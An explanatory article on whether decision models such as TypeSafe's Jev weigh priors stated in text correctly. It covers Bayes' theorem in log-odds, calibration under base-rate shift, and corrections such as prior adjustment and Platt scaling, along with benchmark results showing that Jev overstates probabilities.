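# Can decision models take prior beliefs as text and update on them sensibly?

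## What it means to give a model a prior in words

A decision model is an AI model that reads a text and returns probabilities for a set of answers its user fixes in advance, without writing any text itself. For example, given an email and the question of whether it is spam, the model might return a probability of 0.7. Decision models became widely known in September 2026, when TypeSafe AI released a model called Jev. Within a month, OpenAI and Microsoft had released decision models too.

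Users of a decision model often know something that the text does not contain. An engineer may know that only 2% of the parts from a production line are defective, while the inspection report on a single part omits that figure. Statisticians call this knowledge a prior, meaning the probability of a hypothesis before considering the evidence at hand. The 2% is also a base rate, the share of cases in a population that have a property, and base rates often serve as the prior for a single case. Decision models accept plain language, as ordinary language models do, so the engineer can type the 2% next to the inspection report and expect the model to use both. Probability theory specifies how to combine them, which makes this expectation testable.

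### Bayes' theorem in odds and log-odds

Suppose a camera inspects the parts and flags 80% of the defective ones and 4% of the sound ones. A defective part is then 20 times as likely to be flagged as a sound one. This factor of 20 is the likelihood ratio of the evidence. It depends only on the camera, so it stays the same however many defective parts the line produces.

Bayes' theorem gives the posterior, which is the probability of a hypothesis H after someone has considered the evidence E:

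P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The same formula holds for the negation, not-H. Dividing one formula by the other removes P(E) and leaves a form that is easier to use:

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. In terms of odds, the equation becomes posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio. A defect rate of 2% means prior odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 20 gives posterior odds of 20 to 49, which is a probability of 20 / (20 + 49), or 29%. Counting parts gives the same answer. Of 10,000 parts, 200 are defective and the camera flags 160 of them, while 9,800 are sound and the camera flags 392. So 160 of the 552 flagged parts are defective, or 29%. Someone who looked only at the camera's accuracy would probably have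 guessed a much higher figure.

Taking the natural logarithm of the odds turns the multiplication into addition. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), measured in nats. In the example, the prior contributes −3.892 nats and the flag adds ln 20, or 2.996 nats. The sum is −0.896 nats, which again corresponds to a probability of 29%. Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance, negative values mean "probably not", and positive values mean "probably".

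The same flag has these effects on four different priors:

| Prior | Prior log-odds | Posterior log-odds | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −3.892 | −0.896 | 29% |
| 10% | −2.197 | 0.799 | 69% |
| 20% | −1.386 | 1.609 | 83% |
| 50% | 0 | 2.996 | 95% |

The flag raises the probability by 27, 59, 63 and 45 percentage points, with no obvious pattern, but it adds the same amount in log-odds every time. Log-odds, unlike percentage points, are therefore a good measure of whether a model has moved far enough.

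### Calibration and coherence

Vendors of decision models rarely promise Bayesian updating. They promise calibration, which is a different property.

A model is calibrated if its probabilities agree with frequencies. Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, writes the condition as P(Y = 1 | p̂ = p) = p, where p̂ is the probability that the model gives and Y = 1 means that the statement turned out true. For example, about 70% of the emails that a model rates 70% likely to be spam should be spam. *Reliable Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, gives an example with images of retinas. Half of the images that a system gives a 50% chance of disease should show disease. A doctor would order different tests at 0.1% than at 30%, even though disease is less likely than not in both cases.

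A model's probabilities are coherent if they fit together under the rules of probability. For example, the chance that a part is defective and the chance that it is sound must add up to 100%, and a part cannot be more likely to be both cracked and rusty than to be cracked. We can check this without knowing the actual condition of the parts.

A model can be calibrated but incoherent, or coherent but miscalibrated. Suppose 10 of 100 parts are defective, and we ask a model two separate questions about each part: "Is this part defective?" and "Is this part sound?" It answers 10% to the first question every time. It answers the second with 100% for 80 parts, all of which are sound, and 50% for the other 20, half of which are sound. Both sets of answers are calibrated, but the model is incoherent because its two answers add up to 110% for each of the 80 parts and 60% for each of the other 20. A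 different model that answers 40% and 60% for every part is coherent, because its answers always add up to 100%, but it puts the defect rate at four times its true value.

In the same example, a model that gives the base rate for every part, whatever the camera shows, is perfectly calibrated, even though its answers do not distinguish one part from another. Good calibration therefore cannot show that a model weighs evidence against a prior.

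### Jev and its relatives

Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, announced Jev on September 14. Diogo Almeida, TypeSafe's founder, had earlier worked at OpenAI on the methods that taught language models to follow instructions. "System One" recalls the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for fast, intuitive judgment. Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, prefers Maggie Appleton's term "decision models", which has remained in use.

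A request to Jev contains a state and one or more questions. The state is the material the model judges, given as a string, a list of strings or a set of named values. Each question has a type, instructions and, if the type requires them, descriptions of the possible answers. The *Introduction* in TypeSafe's documentation lists three types. A choice question asks the model to pick one option from a list, and returns a probability for every option. A score question asks for a rating on a scale whose levels the user describes. A noul question gives the model a statement and returns the probability that it is true, as a number between 0 and 1. "Noul" is short for Bernoulli, the name of the probability distribution for a yes-or-no event.

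Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) records a real case in which a customer complains that a third payout in one week has bounced and that two contractors are waiting for their money. Jev gave a probability of 0.97 that billing should handle the ticket, 0.89 that the customer needed a reply that day, and 0.07 that the customer was asking for a refund. For frustration, it put 0.66 on "Frustrated" and returned an average level of 2.34. The levels run from 0 for "Calm" to 3 for "Angry", so that average is consistent with the remaining 0.34 being on "Angry". Jev returned all four answers together in 0.45 seconds.

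According to TypeSafe's documentation, the questions run in parallel and in isolation against the same state. The probabilities within one choice question form a single distribution, but nothing ensures that the answers to two separate questions are coherent, since neither question has access to the other. A user who wants a prior to apply to every question can write it in the state, because a prior in one question's instructions reaches only that question.

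Accounts of how Jev works come partly from the company and partly from outsiders' guesses. In the announcement, Almeida promised calibrated probabilities with every answer, named the training method (Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions) and mentioned that Jev has a new architecture and samples in parallel. Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026) pointed out that the company published neither the model's weights (the numbers set during training) nor a model card (the usual document on how a developer built and tested a model).

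Hume (2026), in *Jev's Architecture Unmasked*, tried to infer Jev's design by sending it 10,000 requests and studying, among other things, how response times changed with text length and whether question order mattered. Hume concluded that Jev is probably a causal transformer, the standard design of language models, in which each position in a text can draw only on earlier positions. On this account, the model processes the state once, processes each question in a separate branch that builds on the result, and reads the probabilities directly off the final internal representation. Hume calls the reconstruction speculative. If it is right, a prior in the instructions comes after the state, so it can't affect how the model encodes the state, only what the model extracts from that encoding to answer the question.

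Outside researchers have tested the calibration claim. *General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), from Fudan University and Shanghai Innovation Institute, introduces a benchmark of 11,257 questions from 36 datasets and reports the expected calibration error on its choice and noul questions. This measure sorts answers into ten bins by confidence, then averages the gap between mean confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Jev's error was 0.053, or about five percentage points, compared with 0.078 to 0.253 for the nine configurations of ordinary language models in the same test.

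That is a good average, but the results can still be poor over part of the range. In *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026), Jev sorted messages into 77 kinds of request. Its answers with a probability of 1.0 were right 97.5% of the time, but those between 0.6 and 0.7 were right only 44% of the time. These two figures fit the meaning of "calibrated" given in Almeida's table, that higher confidence goes with higher accuracy, but they fall well short of calibration as statisticians define it.

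Calibration also differs from skill. In the test by Duan and colleagues, the small open model Intern-Decision-2B had a calibration error of 0.021, less than half of Jev's, but answered 56% of the questions correctly, compared with 78% for Jev.

For priors, two pieces of TypeSafe's advice matter more than its calibration claim. The company recommends questions that a knowledgeable person could settle in a few seconds, and tells users to split any question that weighs several independent factors and combine the answers in their own code. According to Botmonster Tech, TypeSafe also warns in its documentation that Jev cannot do arithmetic. Combining a base rate with evidence means weighing two factors by multiplying. A user who writes a prior into the state is therefore asking for something close to what TypeSafe advises against, although the request format allows it.

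Imitations of Jev appeared quickly. Botmonster Tech counted more than 3,000 public code repositories exploring Jev within five days. Kev, one of the early open reproductions, builds on Qwen 3.5, a family of open-weight language models. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) presents a service built with the company's GPT-6 Luna model, and Willison (2026), in *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, found that it supports the same three question types as Jev. Srivastava (2026), in *Microsoft-Decision-1*, introduced a model that Microsoft made by further training Qwen3.5-9B. In November, Microsoft (2026) released version 1.1, which starts from the open model Gemma 4, accepts images and, according to the company, is better calibrated. Accuracy ranged from 25% to 79% among the 16 decision models that Duan and colleagues tested.

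Most of these products began as language models, and the conversion can require little change. A language model writes by scoring every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. For the first token of the answer, Duan and colleagues keep only the scores for the labels of the permitted options and read them as probabilities. This turns an ordinary language model into a decision model without additional training, though they then train their own models, SII-Decision-4B and SII-Decision-27B, further. Experiments on language models that answer in a single pass are therefore also informative about decision models.

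The main difference is that a language model can think, meaning it can generate intermediate reasoning before it answers. It can write out "1 to 49, times 20" and work from the result, whereas a decision model has to get from the text to the posterior in one pass. Thinking added six to nine percentage points to the accuracy of open-weight language models on Duan and colleagues' benchmark.

### Three routes for a prior

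A model can get a prior from the text it is given, either as a number or in ordinary words, or from what it learned in training.

A prior stated as a number is the easiest kind to test. "Of the parts from this line, 2% are defective" corresponds to log odds of −3.892 nats, so an experimenter can calculate what the answer should be. But 2% is the right prior only if the part is an ordinary sample from that line. If an inspector set it aside because it looked strange, the prior should be higher, and a model that departs from 2% may be making a sensible inference.

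People usually express what they expect in ordinary words, such as "defects are rare on this line" or "the foreman suspects a bad batch". "Rare" has no exact log-odds, since it might mean one part in fifty or one in ten thousand. Experimenters can still check whether the model's answer is lower after "rare" than after "common", and whether an intermediate phrase produces an answer in between. The proper weight for the foreman's suspicion also depends on how often the foreman is right, so a model should neither adopt the suspicion outright nor ignore it.

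Training leaves a prior in a model's weights, whether or not the user wants one. The model has expectations about spam, defects, diseases and much else, and these shape its answer when the text supplies no base rate. One way to expose them is to ask a question with almost no evidence. Willison had Jev judge every city in the San Francisco Bay Area on the question "Good city?". Cupertino ranked highest and East Palo Alto lowest. Willison used the result to warn that a bare number can conceal bias.

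A stated prior should replace the one in the model's weights for the case at hand, but the model may blend the two instead. Suppose training has led a model to expect 20% of parts to be defective, and the user writes 2%. If the model uses the midpoint on the log-odds scale, −2.639 nats, its effective prior is about 7%. After the camera's flag, the model gives a 59% probability that the part is defective, twice the correct 29%, even though it gave the flag the correct weight and made some use of the user's figure.

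### The log-odds standard

For most texts nobody knows the true likelihood ratio. How many times more probable is the wording of a particular email if the email is spam? Without that number no one can calculate the correct posterior. But Bayes' theorem also fixes how the posterior must change, and for this the likelihood ratio is unnecessary. Give the model the same evidence twice, with a stated prior of p₁ the first time and p₂ the second. The evidence adds the same amount to both answers and drops out when one subtracts:

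log-odds(answer with p₂) − log-odds(answer with p₁) = log-odds(p₂) − log-odds(p₁)

If only the stated prior changes, the log-odds of the answer should change by the same amount as the log-odds of the prior. Raising the defect rate from 2% to 20% adds 2.506 nats, so an answer of 29% should become 83%. Dividing the actual change in the answer's log-odds by the expected change shows how heavily the model weights the prior. A ratio of 1 matches Bayes' theorem, and a ratio of 0 means that the model ignored the change. The model underweights the prior if the ratio is below 1 and overweights it if the ratio is above 1. A model that went from 29% to 50% would have a ratio of 0.36, and one that went from 29% to 95% would have a ratio of about 1.5.

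The blending model shows why testing with two priors is better than testing with one. At a stated prior of 20%, the user's figure matches the model's own expectation, so its answer of 83% is exactly right. A tester who tried only that prior would conclude that the model updates correctly. But its answers at 2% and 20% differ by 1.253 nats, which gives a ratio of one half.

For choice questions with more than two options, the same rule applies to each pair of options. When the priors change, the log of the ratio between the two options' probabilities should change by the same amount as the log of the ratio between their priors.

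The standard applies only if the sentence that states the prior does not change what the evidence means. "20% of parts are defective because the camera lens is cracked" fails this condition because it changes the likelihood ratio as well as the base rate. Answers of exactly 0 or 1 are also a problem. When Willison asked OpenAI's service whether a photograph of two pelicans contained any mammals, it returned 0.0, which is minus infinity in log-odds, so no finite prior can shift it. Jev's answers of 1.0 in Islam's test cause the same problem if a program takes them literally, although a record of 97.5% corresponds to only 3.66 nats. Experimenters therefore need evidence that leaves some room for doubt, or a rule for handling zeros and ones.

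A model meets the standard if its two answers are coherent with each other, even if it badly misreads the evidence in both. If a coherent model also reads the evidence correctly, and the user states the true base rate, its answers will be calibrated for that user's cases. Molas holds that Jev cannot be calibrated for everyone, because calibration depends on each user's data, which Jev never sees. Stating a base rate in the text is the obvious way to supply part of that missing information.

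## One email, two companies: the base rate the model does not see

Suppose a retailer and a law firm both use Jev to filter their email and define spam the same way. Spam makes up half of the retailer's mail but only a tenth of the law firm's. Both receive the same email and send Jev the same question about it. The two requests are identical, so Jev returns the same probability to both, apart from random variation between calls. Molas's argument that Jev cannot be calibrated for everyone rests on cases like this.

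To put numbers on this, suppose the only useful clue in the email is a link to an unknown website. At both companies, 40% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail contain such a link, so the likelihood ratio is 4. Out of 1,000 emails, each company would see:

| | Retailer | Law firm |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 500 | 100 |
| Spam with a link | 200 | 40 |
| Legitimate mail with a link | 50 | 90 |
| Share of emails with a link that are spam | 80% | 31% |

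If Jev answers 80%, it is right for the retailer but far too high for the law firm. An answer of 31% would be right for the law firm but far too low for the retailer, and anything in between would be wrong for both. In log-odds, the two correct answers differ by ln 9, or 2.197 nats. This gap is the same for every email, whatever clues it contains, because only the prior differs between the companies. The law firm's error is therefore a constant offset that can be corrected.

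The offset matters less when the evidence is strong. With a likelihood ratio of 10,000, the correct answers are 99.99% for the retailer and 99.91% for the law firm, and few users would care about the difference. A change of base rate therefore does more harm when more texts are ambiguous.

*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) measured this on five public datasets by resampling the test texts so that the share of each class changed while the texts within each class stayed the same. Over 200 random changes of moderate size, Jev's calibration error moved by an average of −1.0 to +1.4 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Individual changes could have much larger effects. For a user who acts only on answers above a fixed confidence threshold, the worst change on a hate-speech dataset raised the error rate among those answers by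 22 percentage points.

### What a promise of calibration can cover

According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*, TypeSafe's training method aims to make answers given a probability of 80% correct 80% of the time. Almeida limits the promise to "System One tasks", the quick judgments the company built Jev for. The most defensible reading is that Jev is calibrated over a broad mix of such tasks, which Molas's argument does not rule out. Across the two companies, 240 of the 380 emails with a link are spam, or 63%. A model that answers 63% for every one of these emails is calibrated for the combined group, although its answer is 17 points too low for the retailer and 32 points too high for the law firm.

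The best evidence for this form of the claim is in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026). Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues pooled 279,925 answers to choice questions from 22 datasets and found a calibration error of 0.028, or about three percentage points. The error varied across single datasets, reaching 0.279 on one where the task is to sort short texts by emotion.

Jev overestimated rare labels when Deußer and colleagues asked it about many labels at once, most of them rare. In one dataset, each request contained a separate noul question for each of 28 emotions. Across these requests, Jev gave an average probability of 20.9%, but only 4.1% of the labels applied. Deußer and colleagues point out that Jev answers each question in isolation, so it cannot take into account that a text usually expresses only one or two of the 28 emotions. The two open-weight language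 models in their test also overestimated rare labels.

TypeSafe's documentation gives users little help with this. Its *Introduction* does not mention base rates. According to *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026), another page calls the probabilities "optimized against outcomes", but this phrase does not specify whose outcomes. Jev also returns a confidence value with each choice, but this adds no information about the user's data. Deußer and colleagues give the documented formula as (K × p − 1) / (K − 1), where K is the number of options and p is the highest probability. With two options and a probability of 80%, the confidence is 0.6 for both the retailer and the law firm.

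The documentation describes decision thresholds as application-specific, and a threshold can correct for a wrong base rate. Suppose Jev's answers are right for the retailer, and the law firm wants to delete only emails that are at least 80% likely to be spam, which means odds of 4 to 1. The firm has to divide Jev's odds by 9, so it should delete an email only when Jev's odds reach 36 to 1, or 97%. Deußer and colleagues chose thresholds on 1,000 labelled examples per dataset. For the 28 emotions, the median threshold was 0.86. On a dataset of unfair contract clauses, tuning raised the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases found, from 0.50 to 0.75. A threshold is enough for a yes-or-no action, but a company that wants to calculate expected costs still needs the right probability.

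### Writing the spam rate into the state

The law firm can respond to Molas by adding a sentence to the state: "10% of our incoming mail is spam." Its request then differs from the retailer's, so Jev can return a different answer. Whether that answer is right depends on several conditions.

As with the factory's defect rate, the stated spam rate has to be the rate among the emails that reach the model. If the law firm's mail server has already removed the crudest spam, the rate among the remaining emails is lower. The spam that got through also looks more like legitimate mail, which changes the likelihood ratios.

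The stated rate also has to replace the rate that Jev would otherwise assume. If Jev assumes 50% and averages the two rates in log-odds, its estimate for the law firm is 57% instead of 31%.

Finally, the model must treat the sentence as background information and not as a hint about the particular email. A hint could lower the probability sharply for some emails and barely at all for others. This is a concern for language models because *Represented but misread* (2026) found that telling post-trained models what share of texts was AI-written moved their answers by different amounts for different texts.

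These conditions may not hold for Jev. Molas cites a report that Jev gave a fair coin a 0.92 probability of landing heads, even though the prompt included the correct probability. The type of question may matter, since *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (2026) found that noul answers followed known probabilities more closely than choice answers did.

### Correcting the odds outside the model

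The law firm can also leave its spam rate out of the text and adjust Jev's answer afterwards. Jev's output odds are the product of a likelihood ratio and some old prior odds. Dividing by the old prior odds leaves the likelihood ratio, and multiplying by the new prior odds gives the answer for the new population:

corrected odds = output odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

If Jev's answer of 80% is based on a spam rate of 50%, the email raised the odds of spam from 1 to 4. The law firm's prior odds are 1/9, so multiplying by the same factor of 4 gives corrected odds of 4/9, or a probability of 31%. This formula assumes that spam looks the same in both populations, and that legitimate mail does too.

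For an ordinary classifier, the old prior is the share of each class in its training data. A general decision model has no training set for the law firm's question, so nobody can look up its old prior, and the correct answer depends heavily on the value we assume. If Jev's 80% rests on an assumed spam rate of 20%, the likelihood ratio must be 16, and the correct answer for the law firm is 64% instead of 31%.

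Iqbal and colleagues estimate the old prior by averaging the model's predictions over a set of development texts, which need no labels. They call the result the implicit prior. By the rules of probability, if the model's predictions are calibrated on a set of texts, their average equals the share of those texts that belong to the class.

The formula needs the prior implicit in the model's answers, even if that prior is wrong. Using the true class share of the development texts instead made calibration worse. In a dataset of financial news, 59.5% of the sentences were neutral, but Jev gave "neutral" an average probability of only 41.0%. Iqbal and colleagues changed the class shares and used an algorithm to estimate the new shares from the model's answers. Jev's calibration error fell from 0.107 to 0.089 when the algorithm started from the implicit prior, but rose to 0.172 when it started from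 the true share. The algorithm treats any difference between the model's average answer and the old prior as a change in the population. Starting from 59.5%, it therefore treated Jev's bias against "neutral" as a drop in neutral sentences and lowered the probability of "neutral" further.

The law firm will also get the wrong correction if it uses the average of Jev's answers on its own mail as the old prior. Suppose Jev's answers fit the retailer's mail, with 80% for an email with a link and 40% for one without. These answers average 45% on the law firm's mail, because fewer of its emails contain a link. Using 45% as the old prior gives a corrected answer of 35% for an email with a link, not 31%. The firm can avoid this error by finding the constant shift in log-odds that makes its corrected answers average 10%, its spam rate. In this example the shift is −2.197 nats, which gives 31% for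 emails with a link and 7% for the rest. The method requires a known spam rate and a set of unlabelled emails.

Zając and Dyrek (2026), in *Are Calibrated Decision Models Calibrated on Markets?*, applied a similar correction to the stock market. For 87 weeks, they gave Jev the week's headlines and asked whether the Nasdaq-100 index would close lower four weeks later. Jev's average answer was 0.48, but the index fell in only 38% of cases. They corrected the log-odds of each answer by subtracting the average log-odds of Jev's answers up to that week and adding the log-odds of the rate of declines since 1990. This lowered the calibration error from 0.101 to 0.015.

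Jev had no skill at this task, so the result is less impressive than it looks. With headlines, its answers stayed between 0.45 and 0.54 and did not separate good weeks from bad ones. After the correction, the forecasts were about as accurate as the historical rate alone. The study does show how much the implicit prior can vary between questions. When Zając and Dyrek asked about a fall of more than 10%, which follows about 4% of weeks, Jev's average answer to the same kind of headlines was 0.24. The implicit prior was about twenty points too high for this question and about ten points too high for the other, so a user cannot measure it once and reuse it for every question.

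Answers of exactly zero still cannot be corrected. Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals, and Iqbal and colleagues found that it gave the correct option a probability of zero in 0.4% to 7% of test examples, depending on the dataset.

### Fitting a correction to labelled cases

Molas recommends a different repair. The user labels a few hundred cases and fits a curve that converts Jev's outputs into probabilities for the user's own data. The standard version is Platt scaling:

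log-odds(corrected answer) = a × log-odds(output) + b

The intercept b moves every answer by the same amount. The slope a stretches or compresses the answers, so a value below 1 makes an overconfident model's answers less extreme. The user picks the a and b that make the observed labels most probable. With a = 1, Platt scaling is the same as the prior correction, and b is the logarithm of the ratio of new to old prior odds. The user can estimate b from the labels without knowing the old prior.

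A slope is useful because decision models' errors often go beyond a wrong base rate. Zhuang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Ranking*, asked Jev whether passages were relevant to search queries and compared its answers with human judgments. When Jev gave a probability above 0.9, the passage was relevant only 66% of the time. Platt scaling fitted on 2,257 labelled query-passage pairs from one year's test removed much of the error on another year's test, which used a new collection of passages.

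Each company should still do its own fit, because the right intercept depends on its base rate. *Learning about Markets from Models* (2026) did this for three firms on a hiring platform, using statistical models that predicted whether a new employee would stay for 90 days. Platt scaling reduced the average gap between predicted and observed retention from 8.4 to 5.4 percentage points at one firm, from 8.8 to 5.9 at another, and from 6.3 to 3.8 at the third. The problem was the same as the retailer's and the law firm's, although these were not decision models.

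Fitting on too few labels can make forecasts worse. Zając and Dyrek also tried Platt scaling on the stock market, where they had only 26 to 87 past outcomes, many of them from overlapping periods. The forecasts became worse than the plain historical rate. The shortage is more severe for rare classes. Of 300 labelled emails from the law firm, only about 30 would be spam.

Iqbal and colleagues compared several corrections on the same answers from Jev. The table gives the average calibration error after they changed the class shares. "Estimated shares" and "known shares" both use the implicit prior as the old prior. For the last column, they first fitted a slope and one intercept per class on labelled texts, then estimated the new shares.

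| Task | No correction | Estimated shares | Known shares | Labelled texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to an assistant | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| Requests to a home assistant | 0.044 | 0.044 | 0.037 | 0.026 |
| Financial sentiment | 0.107 | 0.089 | 0.063 | 0.038 |
| Hate speech | 0.271 | 0.254 | 0.183 | 0.071 |
| Type of question | 0.059 | 0.049 | 0.046 | 0.037 |

Iqbal and colleagues treat the known shares as a theoretical reference because they assume a user would not have them. But a law firm that tracks its spam rate does have them, and can use the correction. It removes about a third of the error on hate speech and two fifths on financial sentiment. Labels do better on four of the five tasks, because most of Jev's error on the harder tasks was there before the shares changed. The labelled sets ranged from 498 to 2,994 texts.

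### Stating the rate or correcting afterwards

No published study appears to have compared stating the class share in the text with these corrections. Iqbal and colleagues never gave Jev the new shares, and Zając and Dyrek never gave it the frequency with which the index falls. The comparison would be easy to run on existing data and would cost little, since Zając and Dyrek paid 1.7 cents for 373 queries.

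Until someone runs it, a company with several hundred labelled cases has good reason to prefer Platt scaling, which also corrects errors unrelated to the base rate. After fitting, the company also knows the old prior, which is the share of spam in the labelled sample. If the law firm's spam rate later doubles from 10% to 20%, the firm can add 0.811 nats to every corrected answer without labelling more emails, provided that the kind of spam it receives has not changed.

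A company that knows its base rate but has no labels can apply the constant shift in its own code. This guarantees that the rate gets its full weight, whereas the weight of a sentence in the state depends on the model. It also follows TypeSafe's general advice to combine separate factors in code.

Writing the prior into the text makes more sense when the prior changes from case to case or is hard to express as a number. For example, the law firm might know that a client promised to send a link that afternoon. A single shift applied to all emails cannot take that into account, but a model given the sentence might.

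Using both methods at once risks counting the same prior twice. If Jev handles the stated 10% correctly and returns 31%, dividing its odds by 9 lowers the answer to 5%. Platt scaling avoids this problem if the company includes the same sentence in the state when it collects the labelled answers, because the fitted intercept then corrects for whatever weight Jev gave the sentence. If the company later changes the stated rate, it will need new labels unless it has checked that Jev adjusts its answers by the right amount.

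## Jev given four options, a prior and a clue

The most direct way to test whether Jev gives a written prior its proper weight is to state every relevant probability in the text, so that only one answer is correct. Duan and colleagues did this with 200 problems about a bag of tickets, separate from their large benchmark. Jev was good at identifying the most likely label for a hidden ticket, but it usually gave that label far too high a probability.

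### Tickets in a bag

Every ticket in the bag is labelled A, B, C or D, and someone has drawn one at random without revealing it. The state describes this setup and gives the number of tickets with each label and the probability of a clue, X, given each label. In 100 of the problems, nobody has checked whether X occurred, so the correct probabilities are each label's share of the tickets. These problems test whether a model can report a prior. In the other 100, the state also gives the result of the check, and X occurred in half of them.

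Here is how such a problem works for one possible bag:

| Label | Share of tickets | Probability of X | Share × probability | Posterior if X occurred | Posterior if X did not occur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20% | 8% | 19% | 55% |
| B | 30% | 50% | 15% | 36% | 26% |
| C | 20% | 50% | 10% | 24% | 17% |
| D | 10% | 90% | 9% | 21% | 2% |

The four products add up to 42%, which is the overall probability of X. Dividing each product by 42% gives the posterior if X occurred.

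In this case the clue changes the most probable label from A to B, and two shortcuts give the wrong answer. Choosing the most common label gives A, and choosing the label that makes the clue most probable gives D. If X did not occur, both shortcuts give A, which is correct. A model can therefore get some of these problems right without combining the prior with the clue.

### The right label with the wrong probability

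Duan and colleagues tested Jev and four language models, three of them both with and without thinking. They recorded how often each model chose the label that was actually most likely, and the average gap, in percentage points, between the model's probability for that label and the correct probability.

| Model | Thinking | Right label, prior only | Error, prior only | Right label, with clue | Error, with clue |
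|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | No | 100% | 53.8 | 67% | 28.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | No | 48% | 18.7 | 38% | 21.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | No | 98% | 2.9 | 46% | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | No | 66% | 9.9 | 43% | 18.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Yes | 81% | 0.4 | 82% | 0.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Yes | 100% | 0.1 | 100% | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Yes | 98% | 0.0 | 93% | 0.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Yes | 97% | 0.0 | 99% | 0.2 |

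When Jev had only the prior, it chose the right label every time, but it gave that label an average probability of 89.35%, when the correct average was 35.60%. Judging by these averages, Jev's odds were 15 times too high. In the factory example, a camera flag with a likelihood ratio of 20 moved the odds by about that much, but here Jev had no evidence beyond the prior.

Someone who ignored the ticket counts and answered 25% for every label would have been only 10.6 points off on these problems. Jev clearly used the counts, since it always identified the largest one, but it exaggerated the differences between them. Turning shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10% into a probability of 89% for A requires multiplying the log ratio between every pair of shares by about 7.5. A model that did this consistently would give the prior 7.5 times its proper weight.

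With a clue, Jev chose the right label in 67 of 100 problems, well above the 25 expected from guessing. This doesn't show that Jev multiplied priors by likelihoods, because a shortcut can solve some of the problems, and the published averages don't report those separately. Jev's probabilities were still too concentrated. Its two highest options received 90.30% in total, whereas the two most likely labels in the example above should receive 60% after X.

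Without thinking, all three language models chose the right label less often than Jev but gave it a more accurate probability. Only Qwen3.8-27B estimated this probability well. On the prior-only problems, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was barely more accurate than a constant answer of 25%, and Qwen3.5-4B was much less accurate than that constant answer.

The comparison is also slightly uneven because the language models had to write their probabilities as text. On a prior-only problem, that mostly means turning the ticket counts into fractions. The answer format also put the chosen label before the four probabilities, so a language model that wasn't thinking had to produce the label before any numbers. This may be one reason these models made poor choices even though their probability estimates were better.

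Thinking removed almost all the error, and every language model came within one point of the correct probability on average. Qwen3.5-4B scored low, probably because it failed to return an answer in most of the problems marked wrong, rather than because it reasoned badly. Duan and colleagues counted a missing choice as wrong but measured the errors only on valid responses, where the model's errors were tiny.

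Arithmetic alone does not explain Jev's errors on the prior-only problems. Duan and colleagues also asked Jev to divide two numbers and pick the whole number from 0 to 100 nearest to the result. It was exactly right in 44 of 100 cases and within one of the right answer in 97. Jev should therefore be able to tell that 40 tickets out of 100 is closer to 40% than to 89%.

Whether the exaggeration matters depends on what the user does with the answer. Suppose the four labels are possible causes of a machine fault. A mechanic deciding which cause to check first should start with A whether its probability is 40% or 89%. But a mechanic who is told 89% might order the replacement part without checking, and if the correct probability is 40%, that would be a mistake six times out of ten.

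### What the probability of an option can mean

A more charitable reading of the 89% is that Jev is reporting its confidence that A is the best answer, not the chance that the ticket has label A. If 40% of the tickets in a bag are A, that chance is 40%, but confidence in A as the best answer should be close to 100% because A is clearly the most common label. On this reading, Jev's answers on the prior-only problems are slightly too cautious.

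The prompts leave some room for this reading. Jev's instructions begin with the question "Which label is on the drawn ticket?", which calls for a single answer, and then ask for the probability that each option is the ticket's label. Duan and colleagues gave the language models a longer instruction, which explicitly ruled out the misunderstanding by saying that the number must not be "the probability that k is the most likely label". They gave Jev no such warning. Still, the request for each label's probability is clear, and a model that followed its instructions would have reported that.

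On most benchmark questions the two meanings coincide. If a customer complains about a bounced payout, a knowledgeable person can tell which department should handle it. Any uncertainty comes from the model's limits, so the chance that "billing" is correct equals the model's proper confidence in "billing". With the bag of tickets, even a perfect reader can't know the label. This could explain why Jev's calibration error was only five percentage points on the benchmark, but it was 54 points off on the bag. A model that learned calibration mostly from questions with settled answers would have had little training in reporting a chance of 36%.

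Base rates should be given with the tickets. If a user writes that 10% of incoming mail is spam, a perfect reader should still be uncertain about an ambiguous email. A model that only reports confidence in the best answer would put the probability of spam close to zero because most mail is legitimate.

TypeSafe's descriptions favour the chance of each option, though some are unclear. Almeida calls Jev's output "typed probabilistic decisions", which could mean either. Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, quotes the documentation: "Higher probability should correspond to a greater chance that the answer is correct". This is ambiguous too, because in the ticket problem the "correct" answer could be the label on the ticket or the best guess. Duan and colleagues use both senses, scoring the choice against the best guess and the probabilities against the chance of each label.

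*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), which tested Jev on 41,500 responses, describes Jev's probabilities as trained to be calibrated against outcomes. The outcome here is the label on the ticket, and A would come up about 400 times in 1,000 draws from the bag, so A should get 40%. The formal definition in *JevBench* (2026) gives the same answer. It treats the output of a choice question as the model's distribution over the options, given that one of them is the answer. The four labels cover every possible ticket, so this condition doesn't change the probabilities.

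Jev's confidence value is only a rescaling of the highest probability. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) confirms this for the later version 1.14.0. For four options, a highest probability of 89.35% gives a confidence of 0.86, and the correct 35.60% would give 0.14. A user therefore can't get both the highest probability and a separate measure of confidence in the best answer from one choice question.

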